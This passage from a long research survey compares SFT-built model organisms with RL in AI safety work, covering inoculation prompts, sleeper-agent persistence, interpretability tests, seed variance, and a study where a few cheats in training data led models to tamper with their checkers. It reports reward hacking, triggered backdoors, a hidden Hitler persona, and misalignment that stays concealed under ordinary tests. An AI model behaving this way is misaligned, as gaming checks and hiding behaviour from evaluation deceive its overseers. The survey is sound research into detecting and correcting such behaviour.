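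The effect was stronger in an experiment with a hidden persona. The training data mixed 90 questions whose answers matched Adolf Hitler's life, all in an unusual format, with 3,000 ordinary examples. Without inoculation, the model claimed to be Hitler 31% of the time when a question used that format. Adding the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training made the claim rare in nine of ten models. But those nine made the claim nearly 100% of the time when given the instruction again, and often did so even when told never to adopt unexpected characters. A different inoculation instruction worked much better, and only very similar prompts undid its effect.

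These results favour the explanation that the model ties the behaviour to the instruction. But they all come from training on responses the model didn't generate, whereas RL would have trained it on its own.

To make their setup more like RL, Dubiński and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write its own training data. They instructed it to answer trivia questions wrongly and everything else truthfully, then used SFT to train it on its wrong answers with the same instruction in the prompt. So that training would still change the model, they discarded every response containing a word that began with "a". For comparison, they trained another GPT-4.1 model on wrong answers written by Qwen3 32B.

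When a test repeated the training instruction exactly, GPT-4.1 trained on its own answers was misaligned 11.6% of the time, and the model trained on Qwen's answers 21.6%. The instruction asked for truthful answers outside trivia, so the models were not simply obeying it. GPT-4.1 trained on its own answers showed no misalignment on harmless prompts with similar wording or on prompts with the opposite meaning.

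Training on the model's own responses also helped DeepSeek V3.1, but not Qwen3 32B. In both models, conditional misalignment generally increased as the training responses became less probable under the model. This fits the earlier finding that SFT on outside text corrects the model most strongly where that text is unusual for it.

Including reasoning in the training data also helped. In the earlier experiment with DeepSeek V3.1, 18.4% of answers after off-policy training were misaligned when the test repeated the instruction. The rate was 6.3% when the researchers trained on a reasoning model's answers with the reasoning removed, and 3.1% when they kept the reasoning. The reasoning often explained that the user wanted a wrong answer, which may have worked as a more detailed inoculation.

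Both changes make SFT more like Anthropic's RL, so they may help explain why inoculation worked better there. Another possible reason is that cheating on tests is less strongly associated with malice than insecure code or a Hitler persona is. However, none of these experiments used RL, and Anthropic's tests didn't include the inoculation instruction, so it is still unclear how much misalignment that instruction would bring back in a model trained with RL.

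Other remedies can hide misalignment in the same way. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversations. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the data, the model gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time in ordinary tests. When the researchers used a system prompt to request each answer as a Python string, the rate rose to 25.0%, and it was still 22.3% for a mixture with only 20% insecure code. Training on 10,000 harmless conversations afterwards worked better, with a rate of 0.41% under the Python prompt.

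There is some evidence of the same problem with RLHF. MacDiarmid and colleagues applied RLHF safety training with chat-like prompts to models that had learned to cheat. According to Dubiński and colleagues, misalignment disappeared in tests that resembled chat, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model acted as an agent. A remedy that looks complete after RLHF therefore also needs testing outside the kind of conversation used in training.

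### Documents in place of the prompt

A developer can't inoculate a model against later training that someone else controls. Jose and Stastny therefore tried to teach the inoculating message in advance. They fine-tuned a model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix flaws. They then ran the same RL as before, without an inoculation instruction.

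The documents seemed to work at first. The model described reward hacking favourably, defended this view in debates and approved of its own cheating more than the original model did. But after RL, models trained on the documents were more misaligned than models trained without them. On a misalignment scale from 0 to 1, the four runs with documents scored 0.37 to 0.55, and the five without scored 0.25 to 0.36. A permutation test gave p = 0.008, the lowest value possible with so few runs.

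Part of the difference was present before RL, because the documents had already raised the model's score on one of the tests. The model was also quicker to learn to cheat. Jose and Stastny doubt that this explains the misalignment, since both sets of models ended up cheating nearly all the time. They suspect that the documents strengthened an existing link between cheating and bad intentions.

A second set of about 19,000 documents did create a new link, however. These documents described reward hackers as consequentialists, who judge actions by their outcomes. A model trained on them gave clearly more consequentialist answers to ethical questions after it learned to cheat through RL. Neither the documents nor the RL had much effect alone. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents on this scale can add an association but do not easily override one from pretraining. They used one model and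 one RL environment, and they trained only a small set of added weights, so a larger effort might override such an association.

The usual checks for remedies tested on SFT models gave a misleading result. The model passed tests of whether it believed the documents, but that belief didn't control what it learned next. A remedy meant to influence later RL can only be evaluated after some RL training.

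### How long a trained behaviour lasts

Researchers also use model organisms to test whether safety training can remove a bad behaviour. The best-known example is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to misbehave only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. The behaviour survived SFT on harmless examples, training on prompts designed to provoke it, and RL for helpful, honest and harmless responses. It was more persistent when the models had been trained on responses that another model wrote after reasoning, with the reasoning removed.

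Other researchers later repeated part of the experiment with Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters, using only SFT to try to remove the behaviour. Whether it survived depended on the model, the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights) and the use of distilled reasoning. Contrary to the original results, distilled reasoning made the behaviour less persistent, and the most persistent case was one of the smaller models.

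Bad behaviour that seemed to have been removed sometimes came back. Training on harmless answers written in the style of a pirate removed it from several models that had kept it after training on ordinary harmless examples. It returned when the researchers then trained a model to stop talking like a pirate. In some other runs, it disappeared early in the removal training and came back later. The removal methods also reduced the models' general abilities.

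The replication makes it hard to treat persistence as a general property of hidden behaviours, though it doesn't refute *Sleeper Agents*, which used different models and also tested RL. A developer who wants to know whether RLHF would remove a particular flaw can't safely infer the answer from a model organism built in another way.

Many organisms have the opposite problem and lose their behaviour too easily. In de la Fuente and Conmy's experiment, harmless SFT erased up to 88% of the trained improvement, but the model's science score recovered, so a developer tracking only its abilities would have thought nothing was wrong. A removal method tested on such a fragile organism may look effective even though almost any further training would have removed the behaviour.

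Part of the fragility may come from training on another model's outputs. de la Fuente and Conmy trained Qwen3.5 4B to show concern for animals or a wish to keep operating. Either GPT-4.1 or Qwen itself rewrote the training responses to make the reasons for the behaviour more explicit. GPT-4.1's rewrites taught the behaviour more strongly but lowered the science score more. Rewrites by Claude Sonnet 5 also lowered the score, while those by a larger Qwen model did about as little damage as the 4B model's own. The damage apparently depended on how closely the text resembled the 4B model's usual writing rather than on how capable its author was.

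Training a model organism on text from a stronger outside model produces a clear behaviour but damages the model, while training it on text it generated itself does less damage but produces a weaker behaviour. If a developer later restores the lost abilities with more training, that training may also erase the behaviour. The result would then be better evidence about repairing a damaged model than about removing a flaw that a healthy model had acquired during RLHF.

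Preliminary work at Anthropic provides the most direct comparison of later SFT and RL. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that described Claude as either frequently reward hacking or never doing so. The documents contained no demonstrations. In a Claude Haiku model, documents describing frequent reward hacking raised the behavior from 4.1% to 7.2% of responses, while those describing none lowered it to 2.9%.

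Copies of the Haiku models then received either SFT or RL. The RL was close to RLHF because a preference model supplied the reward. Both kinds of training removed most of the worst effects, such as overwriting the code that graded a program. Smaller effects tended to survive RL more often than SFT. For example, the documents no longer had a significant effect on political flattery after SFT on Anthropic's production data, but some effect remained after RL.

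Hu and colleagues think this is because SFT brings in outside responses, while RL works with what the model already produces. That fits the earlier argument about the RLHF optimum. It can't be the full explanation, because the harmless examples in de la Fuente and Conmy's experiment contained the model's own reasoning and still erased most of the behaviour. Developers also normally use SFT and RL in sequence, which should weaken the effects further. But later RLHF may not remove a behaviour that later SFT removes.

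### Organisms that are too easy to read

Most tests of interpretability tools, which look inside a model for signs of a hidden behaviour, also use model organisms made with SFT. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) examined how much the results depend on how an organism was made. The current version covers 61 organisms built from two models with about a billion parameters each.

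The researchers taught each model one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military discussions. They used seven techniques, none of which involved RL. Four were forms of SFT, on either example conversations or synthetic documents, with or without unrelated data. Two were forms of DPO applied to a finished model, with or without unrelated data. In the seventh, "integrated" technique, they worked the quirk into the preference data and repeated the model's original DPO stage.

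A stronger quirk might be easier to detect, so Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the training until models with the same quirk showed it at similar rates. They then tried four interpretability tools, including an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words, and the logit lens, which translates activations into the words they make more likely.

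Each tool's success varied widely with the training technique, even for the same quirk at the same strength. The integrated organisms were often among the hardest to read, but otherwise no technique was consistently easy or hard. The ranking changed with the quirk, the tool and sometimes the base model. Adding unrelated data, which earlier work had recommended to make organisms more realistic, had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, it made the quirk harder to find in two, made it easier to find in two and made little difference in four.

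Distillation had the largest effect. Szablewski and colleagues used the organisms as teachers and trained a clean model of the other type on their responses. At the same quirk strength, activation oracles identified the quirk in 16.3% of tests on students of the trained organisms, compared with 41.1% for the organisms themselves. The rate was lowest for students of DPO-trained teachers, at 5.6%.

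These students were trained with SFT, so SFT doesn't always leave an obvious trace. The researchers suggest that the original organisms were easy to read partly because their training text was stylistically unnatural. The students were instead trained on a teacher's responses, which were ordinary apart from the quirk. As with forgetting, the data used for SFT seems to matter at least as much as the use of SFT itself.

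### Making organisms more realistic

Training can also make an organism unrealistic by damaging it. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) propose checking whether an organism shows the intended behaviour, whether it has kept its general abilities, and whether its reasoning and activations still look natural. They applied these checks to 80 released organisms that followed a hidden rule when making decisions, such as whether to buy a car. SFT had left the organisms with 86% of the original model's chat score but only 47% of its score for natural reasoning. Retraining them with DPO recovered much of the loss.

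Across 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' model organisms, the logit lens worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76) and chat quality (0.61). These are only correlations, but they suggest that some interpretability tools may have looked worse than they are because the test models were damaged.

Wang and colleagues recommend DPO over SFT and advise against routinely adding chat data. They also suggest moving the finished organism part of the way back toward the original model:

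W = (1 − q) W₀ + q W₁

W₀ are the original weights, W₁ are the organism's weights, and q is a number between 0 and 1. Merging the two sets of weights leaves the organism unchanged at q = 1 and removes the behaviour at q = 0. Researchers look for a value in between that keeps the behaviour while restoring most of the model's abilities and natural style. In a new set of organisms with demographic biases in medical reasoning, merging preserved abilities and naturalness better than the other recipes.

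Szablewski and colleagues instead recommend integrated and distilled organisms, mainly because they are harder tests. Harder tests help expose weak tools, but they aren't necessarily realistic, since a flaw that arises during RLHF might leave a trace quite different from those in any of these organisms. Neither proposal includes organisms whose behaviour came from RL, and DPO on prepared pairs lacks RL's sampling loop. Developers can already run more realistic tests on models that learned to cheat through RL, although someone then has to establish independently what those models learned.

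### What success on an SFT-made organism can support

If a tool finds a hidden behaviour in a model organism made with SFT, it can detect at least one kind of trace that training leaves. Many tools struggle to do even this. But the tool's success rate on such organisms can't be used to estimate how often it would find flaws learned through RLHF. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, a probe that had worked almost perfectly on a sleeper agent did little better than chance on a model trained with RLHF. A tool should at least succeed on organisms made in several ways before anyone relies on it for a model whose flaws are unknown.

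A tool's failure on an easy model organism is usually stronger evidence than a success, since the tool has missed a behaviour researchers planted and knew to look for. They should still check that the organism remains a competent model, because damage may have made it harder to read.

How much an SFT result tells us about a remedy under RL depends on what the remedy is supposed to prevent. If an inoculation prompt reduces misalignment after SFT, that is good evidence that the model can separate a requested behaviour from its general character. It doesn't show how often the model will cheat after RL, because during RL the prompt also changes which responses the model tries. SFT tests can also underestimate a remedy. Persona-preserving regularisation and Anthropic's version of inoculation both did worse under SFT than under RL, so a poor result on an SFT model is not always a good reason to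 abandon a remedy.

A successful test on a model given a flaw through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is most directly useful when the real model would also acquire the flaw through SFT, as in distillation from a model that cheats. Even then, the result may depend on the base model and the training text. For RLHF, a remedy that works on the SFT model is worth testing with the real reward model. That test should include both ordinary prompts and prompts that resemble the training data.

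## How much results move with the seed and the training data

Many experiments that compare training methods use one run per condition, so a fall in cheating from 50% to 43% could come from the remedy being tested or from the seed. Before comparing SFT with RL, researchers need to know how much each method's results vary by chance.

### Three sources of variation

Suppose a researcher trains R models with the same recipe and different seeds, tests each on the same N questions, and samples k answers per question. Some training runs turn out better than others, some questions are harder than others, and a model may answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time. If these effects are independent and add up, the variance of the mean score is

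Var = σ²_run / R + σ²_item / N + σ²_answer / (R × N × k)

Each σ² is the variance from one source, and it is divided by the number of independent draws in the average. More test questions shrink the item and answer terms but can't reduce the run term, because an unlucky training run affects the score on every question. With a million questions and one run, a researcher would know almost exactly how good that model is, but not how good the recipe usually is. Training more models doesn't reduce the item term, since they are all tested on the same questions.

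When two models answer the same questions, much of the item term cancels because a hard set of questions lowers both scores, but the run term doesn't cancel because each model comes from its own training run. Testing at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely next token, removes nearly all of the answer term but doesn't change the run term.

A fuller formula would include another term, divided by R × N, because runs also differ in which questions they get right. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, trained RoBERTa-large, an older language model, with five seeds. Accuracy on a set of yes-or-no questions averaged 85%, with a standard deviation of less than half a point, but pairs of models disagreed on about 5% of the questions on average.

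Variation between training runs has been documented since at least 2020, when Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned Google's BERT model 2,100 times on four classification tasks for *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*. They varied only the initial weights of the last layer and the order of the training data, and the two contributed about equally to the spread in scores. The standard deviation across runs was 6.9 points with 2,500 training examples, partly because some runs failed to learn the task, and 0.3 points with 67,000. Choosing the best of hundreds of runs raised BERT's score on the smallest dataset from the published 70% to 77%, with no change to the method.

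### One recipe, three scores

Modern models can vary just as much. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) used SFT to teach models from Alibaba, OpenAI and NVIDIA to reason in Greek. Accuracy didn't improve, so they spent weeks building new versions of the training data. Eventually they trained one model three times on the same data, changing only the seed.

The model was Alibaba's Qwen3.6, which uses about 4 billion of its 36 billion parameters for each token. Training used LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. The seed determined the initial values of the added weights and the order of the data. All three models answered the same 1,000 questions on mathematics, common sense and logic at temperature 0.

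| Seed | Overall score | Logic score | Answers not in the requested form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% |

The overall scores span 7.7 points, with a standard deviation of 4.4. That range is larger than every difference between datasets and recipes that Kirouane and Petrocheilos had been trying to explain.

A larger test would hardly have reduced the uncertainty. The reported margin of error from the choice of 1,000 questions is 3.4 points either way. If that is a 95% margin, the standard error is about 1.7 points, and combining it with the spread between runs gives a total of 4.7 points. Unlimited questions would reduce the total only to 4.4 points, which is the spread between runs alone.

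To find how many runs a reliable comparison needs, they used a standard power formula:

n ≥ 2 × ((1.96 + 1.28) × σ / Δ)²

Here n is the number of runs per condition, σ is the standard deviation between runs, and Δ is the true difference between the conditions. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 1.28 gives a 90% chance of detecting a difference of Δ. The factor of 2 is there because both conditions vary.

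Kirouane and Petrocheilos's largest difference between two single runs was 6.3 points. With σ = 4.4, the expression in the outer brackets is 2.26, so n must be at least 10.2, or 11 runs per condition. A difference of 3.2 points requires n to be at least 39.7, or 40 runs per condition, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of runs. They didn't have the resources for either experiment.

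These numbers are very uncertain, because three runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation σ. If scores are normally distributed, the 95% interval for σ runs from 2.3 to 27.7 points. Detecting a difference of 6.3 points takes 3 runs per condition at the low end of that range and about 400 at the high end.

The scores may not be normally distributed either. Two runs scored near 76 and one near 69, which looks more like an occasional failure than even scatter. The low run lost about 20 points on logic, which lowered its average over three subjects by 6 to 7 points. In one case where a new seed lowered the logic score, the model had started answering "unknown" to true statements. Its accuracy on true statements fell from 84.7% to 17.3%, but its accuracy on false and undecidable statements did not change.

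If a third of runs fail like this, then 44% of the time two runs of the same recipe will differ by about 7 points. But one failure in three runs is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%.

Some results were so large that they didn't need this calculation. The original model reasoned in Greek on none of the 1,000 questions, while all three trained models did so on almost all of them. The typical length of their reasoning was also similar, between 132 and 152 words. A spread that makes small accuracy differences meaningless may therefore not matter for a large change in behaviour, though a measure so close to 100% has little room to vary.

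### What further controls changed

Kirouane and Petrocheilos selected 15,607 training examples whose reasoning showed the most trial, checking and correction. They predicted that this selection would beat a random one by more than 2 points. The model trained on the selected examples scored 69.5, and the one trained on random examples scored 69.0. A model trained on the full pool of about 62,500 examples also scored 69.5.

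They conclude that data selection has no effect, but the same noise weakens this conclusion. If σ is 4.4, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 6.2 points, so selection could have helped or hurt by several points and still produced this result.

One accuracy effect was still detectable because there were 15 separately trained Qwen models to compare. Six had trained only on examples with reasoning, and nine had gone on to a second phase that mixed in ordinary conversations. The reasoning-only models averaged 73.6 and the others 66.7. Randomly splitting the models into groups of six and nine would produce a gap this large about once in 1,250 times. However, the models also used different versions of the data. Comparing only models trained on the same version left too few for a firm test; p was 0.125 and could not have been lower than 0.0625.

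The variance formula covers only random error. More runs can't remove an error that every run shares, such as one caused by a flawed test. All 12 fine-tuned models tested on common sense did worse than the original, by 3.0 points, which looked like a well-replicated case of forgetting. But when Kirouane and Petrocheilos repeated 300 of the questions and asked for only a letter as the answer, the trained models scored 1.7 points higher than the original.

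### What RL changed in the Greek model

They then applied RL to a finished SFT version of the Qwen model, using GRPO with automatic rewards on 2,000 prompts. One run rewarded answers that were correct, complete and in the requested form. A second also rewarded reasoning in the language of the question, and a third added a reward for following instructions about which language to reason in. A control run received random rewards. All four runs used the same starting model, seed and data order.

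| Measure | SFT model | RL, random reward | RL, basic reward | RL, basic reward plus obedience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers not in the requested form | 24.1% | 22.1% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| Answers leaked into the reasoning | 3.5% | 3.6% | 0.0% | 0.02% |
| Obeys a request to reason in English about a Greek question | 44.8% | 44.1% | 48.8% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy | 73.7% | 74.0% | 77.2% | 77.0% |

RL largely fixed the format, and the control shows that further training alone would not have done so. Obedience improved, but by less than the target set in advance. All the models still reasoned in Greek on about 98% of Greek questions, so RL did not undo what the models had learned from SFT.

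Kirouane and Petrocheilos don't claim the accuracy gain, because it is smaller than the 7.7-point range from repeating SFT on the original model. But these RL runs all began from one SFT model, so the gain should be compared with how much results vary when only the RL stage is repeated, which they didn't measure. All three runs with meaningful rewards gained between 3.3 and 3.5 points, and the control gained 0.3. The gain may well be real, although part of it probably comes from more answers being in the form the scorer expects.

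The format result may depend on the SFT seed. In the earlier SFT experiment, the share of badly formatted answers ranged from 3% to 41% across seeds. If RL had started from an SFT model at the low end of that range, it might have had few formatting errors to fix.

### Seeds and safety findings

The seed can also determine whether an experiment finds emergent misalignment. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, then used SFT to train 12 open models on insecure code, with two seeds each. The models completed 240 neutral sentences three times each, including one about what they would do if someone betrayed them. A judge model scored every completion from 0 to 10 for alignment. To separate the effect of insecure code from the effect of fine-tuning in general, Schreiber and Goldstein compared each model with a copy trained on secure code.

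Only two of the 12 models were significantly more misaligned than their copies with both seeds. Three more were so with one seed, and the other seven with neither. These are the five models with an effect:

| Model | Loss of alignment, first seed | Loss of alignment, second seed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
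| DeepSeek-V3.1 base | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B base | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

A researcher who trained Llama once might therefore have reported either a clear effect or none. But the division between consistent and inconsistent models is less sharp than it looks, because all ten differences are in the same direction, and Llama's non-significant difference of 0.99 is nearly as large as Qwen3-235B's significant 1.02.

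With 720 completions per model, the significance tests can show that one particular model differs from its copy, but not that the recipe usually produces such a difference. By the variance formula, that would take an estimate of the spread between training runs, which the tests don't include and two seeds are too few to provide.

The second seed produced the larger effect in all five models. If the seed's influence were unrelated across models, the same seed would produce the larger effect in all five about one time in 16. This pattern could be a coincidence, or the second seed may have put the same training examples in a more harmful order. Dodge and colleagues found that some data orders were consistently better than others for a given dataset.

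The seed also affected the proposed remedy, which was to stop training early. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of the models during training and found that misalignment tended to appear late, after the models had learned most of the coding task. On average, the models had learned 93% of the task by the last copy without a significant loss of alignment. For Qwen3-235B, however, that copy came at step 24 with one seed, when the model had learned 97% of the task, and at step 12 with the other, when it had learned 75%. A developer who chose the stopping point from the first run would have stopped the second too late.

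Model size mattered too. Both consistently affected models had more than 200 billion parameters, while the seven unaffected models had between 4 and 120 billion. The largest of these was evidently GPT-OSS 120B, but it became broadly misaligned in Yudelson and Ivanov's SFT experiment on insecure code. The two teams used different training settings and tests, so the seed is only one possible reason for the different results.

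Safety scores can also vary widely between seeds when the training data is harmless. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) trained two small models, one from Meta and one from Mistral, on two ordinary instruction datasets with five seeds. It then counted how many of 440 unsafe requests the models fulfilled. In the most extreme case, after four passes through the data, Meta's 1-billion-parameter Llama model fulfilled 73% with one seed and 82% with another.

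Those figures come from tests at temperature 0.7, so they combine the effect of the training seed with chance in the answers. Fraser and colleagues separated the two by testing at temperature 0, which left only the effect of training, and by testing a single model five times. Scores also differed between repeated tests of one model, and they varied more after fine-tuning than before. Fine-tuning on these datasets still made the models substantially more harmful in every case. The direction of the effect was reliable, but if a remedy lowered the score by 5 points in one run, the seed could easily explain the drop.

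### The spread under SFT and under RL

If RL results vary more than SFT results, an RL experiment needs more seeds than its SFT counterpart. Very few studies have run both methods with several seeds on the same tasks. *SD-Search* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) trained 3-billion-parameter Qwen models to answer questions using a search engine, with five seeds for each of two RL methods and one SFT method, Thinker. The RL reward was computed automatically from how well the final answer matched a known one.

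Average accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.8 points for both RL methods and 0.7 for SFT, which Ma and colleagues describe as slightly more stable. But with five runs per method, the true standard deviation for RL could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to three and a half times that for SFT.

The RL and SFT runs also differ in more than the training method. The RL runs began from a base model, whereas the SFT runs used an instruction-tuned model and examples prepared with a 72-billion-parameter teacher. One passage in the paper describes Thinker as having an RL stage after its SFT, which would leave no pure SFT method in the comparison.

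The standard deviations depended more on the size of the test than on the choice of method. They were 0.6 or 0.7 points on a test of more than 11,000 questions and between 2.2 and 2.8 on one with 125. Models differ in which questions they get right, and those differences average out less on a small test.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MLToolBench*, measured how much results varied from the RL stage alone. They trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to diagnose problems in machine-learning projects, first with SFT and then with RL. The model earned a reward if an automatic test showed that its submission improved enough on a starting solution. A second version, SPICE, added a reward for each useful step. It measured a step's usefulness by how much more likely the model was to take it when shown summaries of successful solutions.

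The success rates across three seeds were 48.0%, 46.8% and 48.8% with the final reward alone, and 69.2%, 68.0% and 68.8% with SPICE. The gap of about 21 points is far larger than the spread between seeds, so seed noise in the RL stage does not plausibly explain it.

All six runs began from the same SFT model, however. For a pipeline with S separate SFT runs and m RL runs from each, the run term of the variance formula becomes

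σ²_SFT / S + σ²_RL / (S × m)

With a single SFT model, S is 1, and adding RL runs does not reduce the first part. Suppose the SFT stage has a standard deviation of 4 points that carries through to the final model, and RL adds an independent standard deviation of 1 point. Three RL runs from one SFT model would then show a standard deviation of about 1 point, while repeating the whole pipeline would give about 4.1. Using the same SFT model makes it easier to compare two RL methods, because the chance variation from SFT is the same for both, but the result may not hold for another SFT model.

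The available estimates are as follows. The intervals assume that scores are normally distributed:

| Study and method | Repeated training | Runs | Standard deviation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirouane and Petrocheilos, SFT | SFT on the original model | 3 | 4.4 | 2.3 to 27.7 |
| Ma and colleagues, SFT | Thinker's training | 5 | 0.7 | 0.4 to 2.0 |
| Ma and colleagues, both RL methods | RL on a base model | 5 each | 0.8 | 0.5 to 2.3 |
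| Yu and colleagues, RL with the final reward | RL stage only | 3 | 1.0 | 0.5 to 6.3 |
| Yu and colleagues, RL with SPICE | RL stage only | 3 | 0.6 | 0.3 to 3.8 |

The two SFT estimates differ from each other far more than SFT and RL differ in Ma and colleagues' experiment. The task, model and test probably affect the spread at least as much as the training method does, so a figure from one project is a poor substitute for measuring the spread in another.

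Average accuracy is also among the steadier outcomes. In the UK AI Security Institute's RL runs, two seeds of the same Olmo model failed one misalignment test 65% and 39% of the time. None of the studies in the table used rewards based on human preferences. RLHF adds another source of variation because reward models that differ only in their seeds can favour different responses. Repeating the policy's training against one reward model doesn't capture that variation.

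### A few bad examples

Changes to the training data can matter more than the seed, even when they look trivial. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when the SFT data used before RL contains a little cheating. In its task, a model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, and it can edit both its solution and the program that checks it. It can pass the check by solving the puzzle, changing the target, or making the checker accept anything. The researchers can always tell whether the puzzle was solved, but the RL reward is based on the checker's result, plus a small reward for format.

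The researchers first applied RL to eight models without any SFT. Two learned to cheat, and the others got better at the puzzles. They then prepared SFT data in the usual way, by collecting solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and keeping those that passed the check. Of the 15,599 solutions, about 1.2% (fewer than 200) were cheats that o4-mini came up with on its own.

After SFT on this data, models that had previously resisted cheating still almost never cheated, so testing at this stage would have shown no problem. During RL, two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters ended up cheating in more than 96% of attempts. Two smaller models stayed below 20%, and Llama 3.1 8B hardly cheated at all.

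Khalifa and colleagues tested whether the cheats were responsible by removing them from the data and repeating SFT and RL with the 7-billion-parameter model. Cheating stayed near zero, and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles. This rules out SFT in general as the cause and fits the earlier calculation for rare behaviours, since SFT on a few cheats can make cheating just common enough for RL to reinforce.

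The proportion of cheats mattered more than their number. In another experiment, with three smaller models, Khalifa and colleagues kept the SFT data at 2,000 examples and made 5%, 10% or 20% of them cheats. Llama 3.2 3B eventually cheated about 80% of the time at every proportion, but sooner when the proportion was higher. Its cheating rate had stayed below 20% after training on the larger dataset, which contained nearly twice as many cheats as the 5% version but far more honest solutions. Qwen2.5 3B's final cheating rate was about 19% with 5% cheats and 45% to 52% with 10% or 20%.

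Khalifa and colleagues report no repeated seeds, which matters most for the models that never cheated. Their RL runs sampled at most about 160,000 responses. If a model would cheat once in 100,000 attempts, and that rate stayed the same until it first cheated, about one run in five of that size would contain no cheating for RL to reinforce. One run without cheating is therefore weak evidence that a model is immune. The large difference between contaminated and clean data is less likely to be due to chance, but another seed could easily change the exact rates and the order of the models.

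### The length of the examples

A feature of the training data unrelated to the question under study can also produce misleading results. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, used SFT to train a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. They measured misalignment by sampling 50 answers to each of the eight questions from earlier studies.

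Training on risky advice made the model misaligned, and training on about 40 examples of safe advice then seemed to realign it. The model stayed aligned even when the researchers went back to training it on risky advice. Taken at face value, these results would mean that a very small amount of good data both realigns a model and protects it from later bad data.

But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues rewrote the safe answers to be about as long as the risky ones, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and a second round of risky advice made the model misaligned again. The apparent lasting protection had depended on the difference in length. The experiment used one model and only SFT, so it doesn't show that length explains other findings about emergent misalignment. Still, researchers comparing good and bad data should match the two for length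 and style before attributing a result to content.

The same confusion could arise in RLHF if the reward model gives higher scores to long answers and safe responses tend to be longer. RLHF may then appear to reinforce safety when it is partly reinforcing length. Training with more seeds would repeat the mistake, but comparing safe and unsafe responses of equal length could reveal it.

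## Results that hold on some evaluations and not others

A finding can hold for every random seed and still depend on the test's questions, prompt format or scoring rule. SFT and RL models can respond differently to a change in any of these, so an apparent difference between the methods may come from the test. All the RL runs in this section used automatic rewards, some random or deliberately wrong, and none used human preferences.

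### Questions chosen for their answers

Betley and colleagues' best-known test of emergent misalignment has eight open-ended questions. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, Betley's team picked these questions after seeing the models' answers, because the answers were interesting. The misalignment rate was 20% on those eight questions but 6% on 48 preregistered questions. If the two sets don't overlap, the average over all 56 is 8%.

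Picking questions this way raises the rate for two reasons. Some questions really bring out the behaviour more often. Others got several bad answers by chance, and their rates would fall if the researchers sampled new answers.

The eight questions are enough to show that emergent misalignment exists, because training on secure code did not have the same effect. They are a poor measure of how common it is, and they may bias a comparison with RL. The researchers chose them because SFT models answered them badly, so an RL model that misbehaved just as often, but in other situations, would look safer than an SFT model. In some of the UK AI Security Institute's RL runs, a single test accounted for most of the misalignment, so the choice of tests could greatly affect the comparison.

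The size of the effect also varies between larger tests. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained GPT-4o on insecure code, misalignment rose by 23.1 percentage points on a deception test, 19.5 on TruthfulQA (a test for common false beliefs), and 13.4 on their own 240 prompts.

### Eight behaviours in place of one rate

A single misalignment rate can also hide what kind of misbehaviour a model has learned. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) built EMERGE, a benchmark that measures eight behaviours separately: abuse, hostility to humans, help with weapons of mass destruction, other dangerous content, deception, discrimination, made-up facts and flattery. It has 3,202 test items and leaves out any on the same subject as the training data. They used SFT to train eight open models on each of 13 datasets, producing 104 fine-tuned models.

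For each behaviour, they measured how far training moved the model towards misbehaving every time:

Δ = (r_after − r_before) / (1 − r_before)

Here r is the share of responses that show the behaviour. A Δ of 0 means no change, and a Δ of 1 means the model now always misbehaves. The formula can make a modest change look large when the behaviour was already common. For example, deception rates were between 46% and 70% before training. If a model started at 60%, a Δ of 0.425 would be a rise of only 17 percentage points.

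Domingues and colleagues also gave all 104 models the eight original questions. The rate on those questions tracked the average Δ well (rank correlation 0.84) but was much worse at showing which behaviours had changed. Among 1,317 pairs of models with identical rates, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour, most often deception.

A researcher who used only the original questions would have missed some changes entirely and called two of the datasets harmless. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code led to a rate of 0.00 on those questions but a Δ of 0.18 for discrimination. Training on wrong mathematics also led to a rate of 0.00, but a Δ of 0.31 for deception.

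These results come from one training run per model and dataset, and some of the change may be lost ability rather than misalignment. Ministral 3 14B had the largest average Δ, but it also lost 6.7 points on tests of knowledge, arithmetic and instruction following. None of the models was trained with RL, so the study can't show whether SFT and RL models with the same overall rate misbehave in the same ways. Højmark and colleagues' findings about reward-seeking suggest they may not.

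### The judge and the scoring rule

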